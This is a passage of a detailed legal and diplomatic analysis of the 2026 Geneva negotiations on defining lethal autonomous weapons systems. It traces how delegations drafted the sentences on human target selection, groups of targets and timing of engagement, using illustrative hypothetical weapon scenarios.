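France described much the same boundary, but in terms of which tasks people take over from the machine. In its view, the definition still covers a weapon if people do part of the identification in advance, by defining a target's parameters, and the weapon then continues the identification by itself. If a human selects the target, as happens with certain munitions, France considered the weapon not autonomous enough to be covered. It thought this even clearer if a human decides to engage and only the firing sequence is autonomous. IHL would continue to govern all these weapons.

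France presented this as its understanding of the December draft, which it was ready to approve unchanged. The draft supported only half of this reading. Sub-paragraph A dealt with upstream identification, but the text did not say that a weapon falls outside the definition when a human selects the target. Readers had to infer this from the word "select", and states had spent the previous year disagreeing about what that word meant.

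A government that wants to exempt the gun with the fire button can also find some support in France's last example. If a human decision to engage puts a weapon outside the definition, the government can point to the operator who presses the button. France did not discuss whether a reflexive press is a decision.

### Lists, profiles and the people who write them

Ireland and Brazil thought sub-paragraph A was too narrow because it mentioned only parameters. Both wanted it to also cover general target profiles and lists of potential targets. Austria asked for these and for the "operational parameters of the system". Switzerland and Sri Lanka made similar requests, and Switzerland explained that human involvement at an early stage should not by itself remove a weapon from the scope.

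Lists are the more important addition because a list, unlike a profile, can name particular objects, such as forty rocket launchers that analysts have located. A government could plausibly deny that such a list is a "parameter". If the text mentions lists, approving all forty launchers is not enough to take the weapon outside the definition when the weapon chooses which of them to strike.

The December wording also referred only to an operator. Pakistan pointed out that engineers may load signatures, thermal shapes and image libraries into a weapon at the design stage, before anyone operates it, and proposed adding the word "profiles". Norway proposed replacing "operator" with "human", which would close the gap more completely.

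Canada gave a legal reason for keeping such weapons inside the definition. It argued that setting target parameters does not alone amount to the judgement that proportionality and precautions require. Norway agreed that setting parameters is not enough in itself, but added that appropriate human involvement depends on other circumstances. Norway's position is easier to defend, because a commander who uses a target profile for two minutes over an empty stretch of sea may have very little left to judge. Both positions support examining these weapons under the rules rather than assuming that they break them.

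Russia wanted to delete sub-paragraph A, and China wanted either to delete it or to discuss it further. Israel also preferred deletion, but as a fallback it would have accepted that setting parameters "to identify categories of targets" does not "in and of itself" exclude a weapon, which was close to what Ireland and Brazil were asking for. So even Israel, which disliked the sub-paragraph, could accept that describing a category is different from choosing a target.

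Türkiye made the only proposal that morning that would have covered token human approval. It suggested that a weapon should not fall outside the definition just because an operator sets the parameters "or is involved in the system's functioning". A government could then no longer have exempted a gun by citing its fire button, because someone who presses the button is involved in the gun's functioning. But the phrase was far too broad, because a pilot who steers a missile all the way to its target is also involved in its functioning. The June text did not include it.

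### The American exclusion sentence

The United States was the first delegation that morning to propose a sentence about which weapons fall outside the characterisation of LAWS. It told the group that LAWS include weapons that states have used for decades, not only future ones. Its examples were ships' close-in guns, loitering munitions, air defences, and active protection systems, which shoot down projectiles aimed at a vehicle.

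It criticized the double negative in sub-paragraph A as hard to follow for anyone who had not attended the talks, and proposed two plainer sentences. One would include systems that can process sensor data to identify targets, determine whether to engage them and start the engagement. The other would exclude a system if "the personnel planning and conducting the attack select the targets" that it engages.

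In support, the American delegate cited the ICRC's explanation that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target. The delegate said the user of a homing munition does both. This was a strong argument because it based the exclusion of homing munitions on the ICRC's own description. If autonomy depends on the user not having chosen the target, a weapon whose user did choose it falls outside the definition, whatever its seeker can do.

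The United States and Israel described the seeker differently. Israel had said in 2025 that a homing missile identifies and engages its target but does not choose it. The United States now said that a homing munition, once activated, can identify, select and engage. The list of three functions already excludes the missile on Israel's description, and a sentence about the crew only confirms this, but on the American description only that sentence can exclude it. States could therefore support the sentence without first agreeing on whether the missile selects its target.

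South Korea endorsed the idea the same morning, and Australia said it would consider the American suggestions positively. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, recounts that delegations finished a first reading of the whole draft on Wednesday and that in den Bosch distributed a modified version of the characterisation that night. The group debated it on Thursday morning, 5 March. It also held informal consultations on Tuesday and Thursday evenings, without civil society present. On Friday, in den Bosch told the closing session that the group was "approaching a landing zone" on the characterisation, according to the United Nations transcript.

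### From the March wording to paragraph 25

The United Nations transcript of 31 August preserves the main part of in den Bosch's March wording because Pakistan read it out when asking the group to return to it. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the next rolling text under 5 June and a draft final report under 7 July. In den Bosch explained that the July report simply incorporated the June text, although he had consulted states and observers on it over three days in late June. The June characterisation became paragraph 25 of the draft report, and its sub-paragraph A became paragraph 25(a), now with two sentences.

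The table shows how the exclusion sentence developed.

| Version | Who acts | What they do | What they settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2 March | Personnel planning and conducting the attack | Select | The targets |
| in den Bosch, March | Personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack | Choose | The specific target or targets |
| in den Bosch, 5 June | The same people as in March | Determine | The specific target or group of targets |

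Read literally, the American version required the same people to plan and conduct the attack. The word "or" allows a planner at a headquarters to pick the target and a crew elsewhere to launch the weapon. The words "deciding upon" also bring the sentence closer to Additional Protocol I's wording on precautions.

The adjective "specific" changed the meaning more. Without it, a commander who ordered a weapon to strike every tank in a valley could claim to have selected "the targets". The new verb removed a different ambiguity. The main paragraph uses "select" for something the machine does, and on the American view a homing munition also selects its target. If the exclusion had used "select" for the crew, both the crew and the missile would have selected the target.

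The June text replaced "choose" with "determine", which is slightly weaker. Choosing suggests that a person had alternatives in mind, while a person can determine a target just by establishing that it is there. The June text also introduced the term "group of targets", which became the main source of trouble in August.

The inclusion sentence had changed as well. Israel quoted an earlier version by in den Bosch, in which a human determines "a set of characteristics of potential targets". The June version refers to "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof", which covers lists of targets as well as descriptions, as Ireland and Brazil had asked. Israel preferred the earlier wording because it thought determining a set of potential targets sounded too much like determining the targets.

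In December the main paragraph required a weapon to perform its functions without intervention by a human operator "in the execution of these tasks". The United States and Russia both wanted to delete those words, and by the summer the text referred only to intervention by "a human operating the system". The deleted phrase had helped to show that programming or launching a weapon is not an intervention. The inclusion sentence now makes this clear for work on targets, but it does not mention launching the weapon or setting its search area, although Austria had asked for operational parameters to be included. A government that treated the launch as an intervention would be stretching the text, since the characterisation would then cover no weapons.

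Norway called the June characterisation "a marked step back" from the previous version. It had wanted to make "identify" optional but gave that up in return for sub-paragraph A, which it had read as covering even weapons with specific, preselected targets. The exclusion sentence then removed those weapons from the characterisation. Norway accepted the result as a compromise but remained concerned about weapons that search for a long time.

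### What the two sentences require

The inclusion sentence refers to "a human being" who "designs, programs or otherwise determines" a set of potential targets or their characteristics. This can be anyone, including an engineer or intelligence analyst as well as the operator. India found the wording clumsy because it was unclear how anyone designs or programs a set of targets, and suggested a more general verb such as "enable". The sensible reading is that the act counts at any stage of the work and by any method.

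Such work "does not exclude" a weapon, which means only that a government cannot rely on it to place the weapon outside the definition. The work is not enough to bring a weapon within the definition. For example, a rifle sight might store a library of vehicle shapes and draw a box around each match, but if a soldier aims and fires the rifle, the rifle still falls outside the definition under the main paragraph.

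The exclusion sentence is narrower about who has to act, since it counts only the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack. If a manufacturer loads the image of one particular warship into a missile at the factory, that does not exclude the missile from the definition unless someone responsible for the attack decides that it should strike that ship. The restriction makes sense because those people can find out what is near the ship on the day of the attack.

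They must also "determine" the target. The draft did not define the word, but it must mean more than knowing. An officer who sees on a video feed which lorry a munition has locked on to knows the target, but the munition selected it. Both sentences of the test use "determine", so they differ in whether its object is potential targets or the specific target. Only determining the specific target settles what the weapon will strike.

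If the personnel have determined the target, the weapon "is not included", even if its hardware could have found a target without them. The sentence applies "when" they determine the target, so the same model of missile can meet the definition in one attack but not in another, much as in the American practice. A legal reviewer therefore has to consider each way crews may use the missile.

The two sentences together draw the distinction that India had described in March, though neither contains the word "nominal". India made this connection itself on 31 August, when it supported the way in den Bosch had differentiated nominal input from input that would "effectively remove autonomy". It equated nominal input with determining potential targets, and the other kind with determining specific ones. This was India's interpretation, but others described the same distinction in their own words. France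 said that the text did not cover a weapon if a human did the targeting in its place. Israel saw a consensus that a weapon is not autonomous when a human exercises judgement and selects its target. The ICRC called paragraph 25 "workable and principled" in its August paper, without mentioning nominal input.

The two sentences deal less well with the older meaning of "nominal". An operator who approves every target on a screen without looking has not determined a set of potential targets, so the inclusion sentence doesn't apply. It would also be hard to argue that this operator has determined the specific target, so the exclusion sentence should not help the government. But the old loophole in the main paragraph remains, because pressing the button is still literally an intervention.

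### Three clear cases

In March, Singapore asked delegations to name the specific types of weapon that sub-paragraph A was meant to include. The two sentences give definite answers for three familiar types, illustrated here with invented numbers.

In the first case, a crew watches a tank through a drone's camera for twelve minutes. The tank is 4 kilometres away. No other vehicle is within a kilometre of it, and the nearest house is 600 metres from it. The crew locks a missile's seeker on to the tank and fires. The missile flies at 200 metres a second, so it takes 20 seconds to arrive. A tank moving at 10 metres a second can cover 200 metres in that time, which leaves it at least 400 metres from the house. Even if another vehicle drives towards it at the same speed, the two are still at least 600 metres apart at impact.

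The crew knew which object the missile would hit, roughly where and when, and what was nearby. The missile set its flight path and the exact point of impact. The missile is outside the characterisation because the crew determined the specific target. An engineer had programmed the seeker to recognise the heat of a tank, but that does not change the result.

In the second case, a crew sends a loitering munition over an area of 15 by 20 kilometres for up to six hours, programmed to strike the first object that matches a tank profile. The munition flies at 100 kilometres an hour and scans a strip one kilometre wide, so it can cover the 300 square kilometres in three hours and search the whole area twice. Intelligence suggests that about 30 enemy tanks are in the area, but the crew does not know where. Suppose the area also contains five armoured ambulances, built on the same chassis, that would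 match the profile.

If the munition is equally likely to meet any of the 35 vehicles first, the crew has about a 3% chance of guessing which one it will strike. The chance that it strikes an ambulance is one in seven. The crew knew the type of target, the area and the longest possible duration. The munition settled which vehicle to hit, where and when, and whether an ambulance counted as a tank. Under the inclusion sentence, the fact that people wrote the profile does not take the munition outside the definition. It falls inside because nobody determined a specific target. Whether the attack would be lawful is a separate question, which the commander would have difficulty answering with those odds.

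The third case is a ship's defensive gun. At eight in the morning the crew sets it to automatic, so it will fire at anything within 2 kilometres that is closing on the ship at more than 150 metres a second. The crew has checked that no airliner or friendly aircraft is due nearby. At eleven, two missiles appear on the radar 6 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, one just behind the other. They come within the gun's range about 13 seconds later, when the first is less than 7 seconds from hitting the ship. The gun chooses which to shoot at first and opens fire.

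The crew set the gun to automatic before the missiles were launched. They knew what kind of object would trigger it and had good reason to think that nothing innocent would. The gun determined which objects met the conditions, in what order to engage them and when to fire. During those 13 seconds an officer could see the missiles and could have switched the gun off, but that did not amount to determining the target. The gun therefore falls within the characterisation. If the officer had instead marked one missile on the screen and ordered the gun to engage only that one, the gun would have fallen outside the characterisation for that engagement.

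China argued in March and again in August that the group should not cover long-established conventional weapons. Norway understood that some delegations hoped to exclude close-in guns and certain fire-and-forget munitions from the definition. The exclusion sentence would exclude a missile fired at a target someone has chosen, but not a gun in automatic mode, because nobody has chosen its target. To exclude the gun, these delegations would have to rely on paragraph 25(c), which could allow particular types of system to be excluded later. Norway saw little need to exclude such guns, because in its view they raise no particular concern about human judgement and control.

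## 31 August to 4 September 2026: the dispute over groups of targets and the timing of attack

On Monday 31 August 2026 the Geneva group began the last week of its mandate, with the meeting room for only 30 more hours. The draft characterisation, which Sari (2026) quotes, still required a weapon to perform all three functions without help from its operator. In paragraph 25(a), the inclusion sentence referred to people who determine "potential targets", while the exclusion sentence referred to people who determine "the specific target or group of targets".

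In den Bosch had suggested only one change to the paragraph, adding a second "specific" before "group of targets". He considered the change stylistic because the existing "specific" was already meant to apply to both targets and groups, according to the United Nations transcript of Monday morning (all the week's transcripts are machine-generated). Delegations spent most of Monday on the paragraph and returned to it on Tuesday. They disagreed about what a group is, and Brazil also asked whether choosing a target is enough if the strike might come days later.

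### When choosing a group counts as choosing a target

Pakistan thought that any mention of groups could make the paragraph ineffective, because armies generally determine groups of targets by their characteristics. A commander who orders a strike on "the tanks in this sector" has determined a group by describing it. If a described group counts as a specific one, the exclusion sentence exempts weapons that the inclusion sentence covers. Pakistan gave the example of a munition that is sent against a category of objects over a wide area for a long time and chooses its own engagements. It called this the paradigm case of the Group's concern.

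Pakistan preferred in den Bosch's March wording, "the specific target or targets", which did not mention groups. Failing that, it would accept the second "specific" if the record showed that a group defined solely by its characteristics did not count as specific.

The ICRC wanted to move the new word "specific" so that the text read "group of specific targets". It argued that the law permits attacks only on specific military objectives, so each objective has to be specific even within a group. Otherwise, a government might take "group of targets" to mean a class, such as tanks in general. Austria, Switzerland, Panama and Colombia were among those that agreed. That afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, Bangladesh said that a "specific group" could leave the weapon to pick individual targets from a broader category, while a "group of specific targets" would mean that a human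 had determined each one.

In den Bosch had deliberately avoided the ICRC's word order. If every member of the group has to be a specific target, he said, the word "group" adds nothing and the text could simply refer to specific targets. Japan and South Korea agreed that the word would be redundant. The drafting point is correct, but it was a weak objection for delegations that wanted every target to be specific. Mexico followed his reasoning and proposed deleting "group of", which produced the wording Pakistan preferred. Austria and Switzerland were also happy with it.

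His argument also suggests that the change was more than stylistic. If "group" adds something in his version, it must be that a person can determine a group without determining each member. The machine could then choose among the members and still fall outside the characterisation.

Russia's position is hard to establish. In the English transcript of Monday morning, it accepted in den Bosch's wording as a compromise and rejected the ICRC's. But the reason it gave, that a whole group might become the target with no need to acquire each member separately, is an objection to in den Bosch's wording and supports the ICRC's. Brazil, speaking later that morning, counted Russia among the delegations that wanted the ICRC's order. The interpretation or the speech recognition may have garbled Russia's point, and UNODA's list of working papers for 2026 has none from Russia to check it against. On Monday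 afternoon Russia said it could agree to a revised sub-paragraph that kept "specific group of targets" if everyone else did, so it is reasonably clear what Russia would accept, though not why.

On Monday, Norway preferred the ICRC's order. It said that the relation between the two sentences was not entirely clear, but that it was willing to treat this as "constructive ambiguity" for later talks. By Tuesday, after what it called extensive conversations, it accepted in den Bosch's order on a narrow reading, according to the United Nations transcript. On this reading, a weapon falls outside the definition in only two situations. In one, the operator has determined a single individual target, such as an enemy vehicle with a particular licence plate. In the other, the operator has determined a single group whose members belong together because they are in the same place at the same time, even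 if nobody has singled them out. Norway's example was a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road. It added that three enemy combatants in different parts of the battlefield would not be such a group, even if the operator had determined each of them individually.

### A convoy, three fighters and a town

The proposals give different results for three imaginary attacks. In the first, a drone crew watches eight tanks drive along one road and sends a munition to destroy any three of them. In the second, a headquarters loads images of three enemy commanders, who are in different places, into a munition that will strike whichever of them it finds. In the third, a commander sends a munition over a town for six hours to strike any tanks there. Switzerland had raised a case similar to the third, in which the targets were all tanks in a populated area over an extended period.

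In all three cases the munition finds and selects its own target, so the exclusion sentence decides whether it falls inside the characterisation.

| Wording | Convoy on one road | Three named fighters | All tanks in a town |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft: "specific target or group of targets" | Outside | Outside | Arguable |
| in den Bosch: "specific target or specific group of targets" | Outside | Probably outside, but inside on Norway's reading | Probably inside |
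| ICRC: "specific target or group of specific targets" | Outside if the crew determined each tank | Outside | Inside, unless the commander determined each tank |
| Mexico and Pakistan: "specific target or targets" | Outside if the crew determined each tank | Outside | Inside, unless the commander determined each tank |

A crew that can see all eight tanks in the convoy can fairly say that each is a specific target. But suppose that four more vehicles are behind a hill, and one of them is an ambulance on a tank chassis. Under in den Bosch's wording, the crew has still determined "the convoy", so the munition falls outside the definition even though it may hit a vehicle that nobody has looked at. The ICRC's wording would have kept the munition inside the definition. The argument for in den Bosch's wording is that armies do attack formations as formations, and a crew that can see one column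 on one road knows a good deal about what it is attacking.

The ICRC's wording is not always stricter than Norway's. It excludes the munition hunting the three fighters from the definition, because people have determined every possible victim, while Norway's reading includes it. If the headquarters sent three munitions, each with one man's picture, Norway's reading would exclude all three, yet it would include one munition carrying all three pictures. The only additional choice left to the machine in that case is which of the three men it strikes. Norway may have been concerned that the surroundings of three men in three places are harder to judge than those of one convoy. That concern is reasonable, but it relates to the conditions of the attack and not to who chose the target.

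In the town example, a useful check is whether a tank that drives in after launch becomes liable to attack. If it does, the commander has determined a rule for membership and left the munition to find the members. This is a description, even though a town is a definite place. A badly drafted convoy order can fail the same check if it leaves the munition free to treat any vehicle that joins the column as part of it.

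### Objections to the inclusion sentence

Pakistan feared that the exclusion sentence might exclude too many weapons, while China and Israel feared that the inclusion sentence might cover too many. China wanted to delete the inclusion sentence as vague, because it might cover missiles that involve human intervention. Israel preferred the earlier wording, about characteristics alone, out of the same fear of covering too much.

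The inclusion and exclusion sentences overlap. Suppose analysts locate nine tanks in the town, and a commander approves all nine and leaves a munition to destroy any three. The inclusion sentence seems to apply because the nine are a set of potential targets, but the exclusion sentence also seems to apply because they are a group that people have determined. Deleting the inclusion sentence would have settled the case in favour of exclusion, but it would also have removed the main protection against treating a written target profile as the choice of a target. In den Bosch warned that removing either sentence would "tear apart the text".

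The United States had a smaller objection to the words "or characteristics thereof". It pointed out that whoever designs a target determines its characteristics, while the weapon's programmers set the criteria for attacking it. For instance, an enemy factory determines the shape of its tanks, and a programmer determines how closely an object has to match that shape. The United States thought the rest of the sentence already covered such criteria, but offered to add "including by setting criteria for the system to engage a target". This would have been clearer, and would not have changed the classification of a weapon like the Harpy. Japan thought the phrase was general enough to also cover limits of time and place.

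### One chosen target and a search lasting days

Brazil accepted that the exclusion sentence was meant to leave out fire-and-forget weapons, which operate so briefly that their operators have a good idea of the circumstances in which they will strike. But the sentence would also leave out a munition that someone directs at one specific target and that then searches for it for hours or even days. Brazil thought such a weapon raised effectively the same problems as an autonomous one, especially if its target was a person. It proposed that the people responsible also be required to determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement".

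A simple calculation supports Brazil's position. A lorry travelling at 15 metres a second covers 300 metres during a 20-second missile flight. In two hours it can cover 108 kilometres, and by then it may be parked beside a school. The munition may still correctly recognise the lorry that the crew chose, but what the crew knew at launch about the lorry's surroundings is out of date. Ireland said more generally that the operator's assessment degrades the longer the system operates.

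On Monday afternoon, in den Bosch added "and the moment of engagement" to the exclusion sentence. Türkiye and Pakistan agreed that people would now have to determine both the target and the moment for a weapon to be excluded, so fewer weapons would escape the characterisation. Türkiye opposed the words for that reason, calling the result a "narrower exit door". Pakistan considered them the most important improvement in the text, and was willing to drop its request about the position of "specific" if in den Bosch confirmed that both conditions had to be met. This was a sensible trade, because Pakistan's main example, a munition released over a wide area for a long time, would fail the new condition whatever "group" meant.

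Türkiye overstated the effect in one respect when it said that fire-and-forget systems and loitering munitions would fall inside the definition because they would fail the exclusion test. A weapon that fails the test must still meet the definition's main paragraph, and on Israel's account a homing missile does not. Türkiye was right on the American account, under which the missile itself selects its target.

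### Moment, circumstances or timing

The strongest objection to "moment" was practical. Singapore took it to mean the exact time of impact, which nobody can fix in advance even for ordinary missiles and torpedoes, because targets move. India mentioned cruise missiles, and China added that weapons triggered by their targets had existed since the First World War. Japan found the phrase too specific, because determining the precise moment may not be feasible, and too ambiguous, because it did not specify what "engagement" covers.

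Israel objected on principle on Tuesday, saying that the essential question was who determines the target. Once the responsible people have done so, it said, the critical judgement is complete, and when the weapon strikes is a separate matter. This argument fits the purpose of the exclusion sentence well, because a person who picks out one lorry has chosen the target whether the strike comes in 20 seconds or two days.

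Brazil's concern fits the law better, because proportionality depends on what is near the lorry at the time of the strike, and the crew cannot judge that two days ahead. Israel wanted the definition to show whether a machine or a person chose the target, while Brazil wanted it to cover weapons whose users could not judge the attack.

Singapore, India and Japan replied that the draft already dealt with time and place, because its measures for using autonomous weapons included limits on duration and geographical scope. But those measures apply only to weapons inside the characterisation. If the exclusion sentence removes the munition that searches for two days from the characterisation, the limit on duration does not apply to it. The 2024 proposal to move "nominal human input" out of the definition and into the rules had the same flaw. France and Denmark gave the better answer that IHL would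 still govern any weapon outside the characterisation.

Delegations proposed several replacements for "moment". For each one, the table shows only whether the exclusion sentence would remove two weapons from the definition: a missile that reaches a chosen lorry in 20 seconds, and a munition that may search for the same lorry for two days.

| Condition added to the exclusion sentence | Proposed by | Missile, 20 seconds | Munition, up to two days |
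|---|---|---|---|
| None | Existing draft | Yes | Yes |
| "and the moment of engagement" | in den Bosch | No, on a strict reading | No |
| "circumstances" instead of "moment" | Britain | Yes, on a loose reading of "determine" | No |
| "and the timing of the attack" | United States | Yes | Depends on whether a two-day window counts as timing |
| "and take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack" | Singapore | Yes | Yes, if the crew considered them |

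Britain's version had the most support, including from France, Ukraine, Norway and Brazil itself. Britain reasoned that the conditions around a strike are what matter, because they bear on how autonomously the weapon is functioning. India asked where the term "circumstances of engagement" came from and what determining them would mean. Singapore thought the problem was the verb "determine", since a crew can restrict a weapon to certain conditions but cannot determine the weather or what the enemy does. South Korea had made a similar point and suggested "anticipated" circumstances. A verb like "foresee" might have served Britain's purpose better.

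The American version relied on the term "attack", which the United States said is inherently limited in time. The United States expected planners to think actively about timing, though not to know the exact moment. Japan preferred this wording because "timing" goes naturally with "determine", and Brazil could accept "attack" in place of "engagement". However, a government could set a very broad period, such as any time before Friday, and say that its staff had determined the timing. Bangladesh had noticed the same weakness in "moment".

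Singapore's final version would have required much less of the crew, who would have had to take the anticipated circumstances into account but would not have needed to know much about them. A crew could have considered where the lorry might go, concluded that it did not know, and still launched the weapon. Brazil rejected the wording because it would still allow a weapon to be launched solely because someone had determined its target, even if the circumstances were completely unknown. South Korea thought the wording balanced and practical. China went further and proposed that the moment of engagement "may also be taken into account", which would have made considering it optional.

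Belgium worried about all these additions for the opposite reason. It thought they might exclude a weapon from the definition as soon as a human had determined both its target and the circumstances or timing of the attack. Nigeria likewise feared that the wording on timing could broaden the exclusion. If a weapon must meet both conditions to be excluded, these fears are mistaken, because any weapon that meets both would already have been excluded under the older wording. The exclusion would broaden only if a government could read timing as a separate ground, so that setting the time of a strike was enough. The confirmation Pakistan requested would have ruled out that reading.

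### "Lethal force" and the bargain

The text that in den Bosch showed on Monday afternoon contained a second controversial addition, a reference in the main paragraph to engaging a target "with lethal force". The United States, Israel and India had asked for these words, and Russia and China wanted lethality in the main paragraph in some form. In den Bosch said he needed the phrase to get consensus. The states that wanted a narrower characterisation would get "lethal force", and those that wanted a narrower exclusion would get "the moment of engagement".

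To protect the second set of states, he relied on paragraph 25(b), which was already sub-paragraph B in the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025). Paragraph 25(b) keeps a weapon inside the characterisation even if it can be used without killing anyone, for example to destroy objects or cause injury. Panama nevertheless asked what "lethal force" meant, and whether a weapon that took off a civilian's leg would fall outside the characterisation. Austria, Cuba and several others saw a contradiction with 25(b).

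In den Bosch and South Korea answered that the phrase described what a weapon was capable of, while 25(b) dealt with what happened in a particular use. This answer holds only if the main paragraph is about capability, and the Monday draft had dropped the word "can". Britain asked to restore the word, and most of those who commented agreed, though Israel and Greece preferred leaving it out. Switzerland suggested keeping "with force" and deleting "lethal". Brazil, Norway, Canada and Belgium could accept this, and the United States was open to it.

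The bargain was unstable because few delegations wanted both halves. Israel welcomed "lethal force" but objected to the words about timing. Brazil objected to "lethal force" and supported the timing condition, though it wanted "circumstances" in place of "moment". Nigeria said it could accept the revised text if in den Bosch removed both "lethal force" and the words about timing. Pakistan came closest to accepting the exchange as he had designed it, since it wanted the timing condition enough to consider "lethal force" if nobody weakened 25(b).

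Some delegations also wanted the definition to depend on what a weapon is designed to do. India and Israel favoured "designed to", and China proposed covering only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Norway objected that hardly any weapon is designed specifically to kill people, so the characterisation would cover only anti-personnel systems, and that design intent is very difficult to prove. In den Bosch gave the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved highly effective against tanks. The wording also mattered for human input, because a manufacturer's statement of purpose could have excluded a weapon from the characterisation before anyone had determined a target.

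South Africa wanted the definition to cover only weapons that "positively identify" a target, hoping that this would make identification more reliable. Norway replied that the change would exclude weapons that cannot positively identify their targets, which it considered a greater cause for concern.

### The paragraph adopted on 4 September

By Tuesday, in den Bosch had two versions of the group wording, several of the timing condition, and a choice between "force" and "lethal force". He planned to take a new text into informal talks that evening. According to the United Nations transcript, he circulated a revised draft of the whole report on Thursday but asked delegations not to discuss paragraph 25 because it might still change. The next day, a few hours before the adoption, he stated for the record how the group understood the paragraph, according to another United Nations transcript.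 He then asked delegations to stop the clock and return at 7:30 p.m.

This explains why Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the talks ended in the early hours of 5 September, with a "significantly watered down" report, while in den Bosch dated the adoption to 4 September.

The adopted wording is in the final report, document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. In den Bosch's statement on Friday shows what became of most of the proposals. The main paragraph now described a weapon by what it "is capable of", and he noted that the group had considered but not adopted proposals about design or primary function. The inclusion sentence kept both "a set of potential targets" and "characteristics thereof", so China, Israel and the United States did not get their changes. The exclusion sentence kept "specific group of targets" rather than the ICRC's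 word order or the shorter wording that Mexico and Pakistan preferred.

He explained that a specific group is one that the people responsible for the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. A category or class falls under the inclusion sentence if the system itself determines which objects in it to identify, select and engage. This gave Pakistan nearly the statement it had asked for on Monday. When he invited comments, nobody disputed the explanation. Türkiye spoke on other points and called the paragraph descriptive and open to future understandings. An explanation by the chair is weaker than words in the text, but a government that now claimed "all tanks" as a specific group would be contradicting a reading it had heard before it joined the consensus.

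It is less certain whether the text still contained the word "lethal" and the timing condition. In den Bosch said that "is capable of" governed everything after it, "including the manner of engagement". That suggests the text still had words about force, but it does not show whether "lethal" was among them. He did not mention timing or circumstances, although Pakistan had asked him to confirm how the timing condition worked. His silence may mean that the condition was no longer in the text, but this is weak evidence, and the result for long searches depends on whether the condition remained.

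Under his explanation, the munition sent over the town falls within the characterisation, because the commander has named a class and the munition determines which tanks belong to it and which to strike. Approving a list of nine located tanks is harder to classify. People have determined each of the nine, so they are not a mere category, but the munition still selects which three to destroy. A government could cite the word "group" in the exclusion sentence, and its critics could cite "potential targets" in the inclusion sentence.

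If no timing condition applies, the convoy falls outside the definition, since den Bosch's example included a formation. This brings the Geneva text close to the American directive, which also treats a formation of tanks as a specific target group. The munition may still choose which three of the convoy's eight tanks to destroy. It is hard to see why that choice should matter for the nine tanks in the town but not for the convoy, unless it is because the convoy is a single group in one place, which a crew can watch and assess as a whole.

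That reason would support Norway's treatment of the three fighters, who are not together. In den Bosch's general explanation supports the opposite conclusion, because it requires only that the responsible people have determined the grouping themselves and does not mention location. On the more natural reading, the munition falls outside the definition, again if there is no timing condition. Norway could still rely on his only example, the formation.

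Whether the definition covers Brazil's munition depends entirely on the timing condition. Without that condition, the definition excludes a weapon that searches for a single chosen lorry for two days, as well as the missile that reaches the lorry in 20 seconds. Britain's wording would cover the two-day weapon, and the American wording would leave it arguable whether two days counts as timing.

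## September to November 2026: what the adopted wording covers and leaves out

Paragraph 25(a) sorts weapons by whether people determined the target of a strike. Neither of its sentences mentions approval, although the concern in 2024 was an operator who approves each strike without looking. Whether that operator's weapon falls inside the characterisation therefore depends mostly on the main paragraph. Since June, that paragraph had described a system that identifies, selects and engages a target without intervention by "a human operating the system", and in den Bosch mentioned no change to that condition when he explained the paragraph on 4 September.

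### Three guns with an operator

Suppose a manufacturer sells a tower gun in three versions. Each one detects a vehicle, classifies it, takes aim and displays "target confirmed" to an operator. The interlocked gun's firing circuit stays open until the operator presses a button, and no software setting can bypass the button. The menu gun has the same button, but its settings include an automatic mode that the crew has orders to leave off. The countdown gun fires after ten seconds unless the operator cancels.

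The adopted wording clearly covers the countdown gun, because the gun can complete an engagement while the operator does nothing. The operator's power to cancel does not change this.

Whether the definition covers the menu gun depends on the words "is capable of". According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch said these words applied to everything after them. He was mainly settling the argument about lethality, but the condition about human intervention also comes after those words. The menu gun is capable of firing without its operator, so it meets the main paragraph even when the operator approves every shot.

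Its owner could then argue from the exclusion sentence that the operator, who is carrying out the attack, determined the specific target by approving it. This argument is respectable if the operator studied the image, could compare it with another source and was ready to refuse. It fails if the operator pressed by reflex, because then the gun had settled on the vehicle and the operator merely let it proceed. In den Bosch expected the responsible people to determine a group themselves, and it would be odd to accept less for a single target. So the 2026 text deals with token approval of the menu gun, without using the word "nominal".

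The interlocked gun is much harder to classify. The plain meaning of the wording suggests that it falls outside the definition, since the operator's press is an intervention. The drafting history also supports this reading. The group dropped the sentence on nominal input in August 2024, did not adopt Ireland's "meaningful intervention" in 2025, and left out Türkiye's phrase about an operator who "is involved in the system's functioning" in 2026. France had also told the group in March that a human decision to engage puts a weapon outside the definition.

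On the opposite reading, merely pressing a button is not an "intervention", because someone who presses it whenever a light comes on never changes what happens and works more or less as part of the firing circuit. In den Bosch also asked states to read the main paragraph and its sub-paragraphs as a single package. Under the exclusion sentence, a weapon falls outside the definition if a human determines the specific target. If a button press had the same effect, a manufacturer could obtain the exclusion without anyone determining the target.

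The literal reading is probably the stronger one for this gun, because the exclusion sentence matters only for weapons that already meet the terms of the main paragraph, and the interlocked gun does not. This reading gives the following results.

| Gun | Can it fire with no human act? | Inattentive operator | Careful operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlocked | No | Outside | Outside |
| Menu | Yes | Inside | Arguably outside |
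| Countdown | Yes | Inside | Inside |

The interlocked gun and the menu gun differ only in their wiring. An inattentive operator behaves the same way at either one, and civilians near the target face the same risk. A manufacturer that wants to avoid the rules has a reason to fit an interlock, which helps prevent accidental firing but does not make the operator pay attention.

The scope of "capable" is also unclear. The ICRC warned in 2021 that a software upgrade could turn a remotely controlled sentry gun into an autonomous weapon. Suppose a manufacturer leaves the automatic mode out of such a gun but can install it in an afternoon. If a possible upgrade counts as a capability, the definition would cover a large share of remotely operated guns with target recognition. If only installed software counts, a government could keep the gun outside the definition until it needs the automatic mode.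 Both readings are consistent with In den Bosch's statement, but the second fits the ordinary meaning of "capable" better.

A clerk at a headquarters might approve targets for a drone many kilometres away. The June wording counts only intervention by someone "operating the system". If the system is the drone alone, the clerk is arguably not operating it, so the approval does not count. If the headquarters software and the drone form one system, as in den Bosch intended for weapons split between devices, the clerk may well be one of its operators. States wanted this broad view of the system to close the loophole of splitting a weapon between devices, but it also makes it easier to use the other loophole, where an approval like the clerk's counts as intervention.

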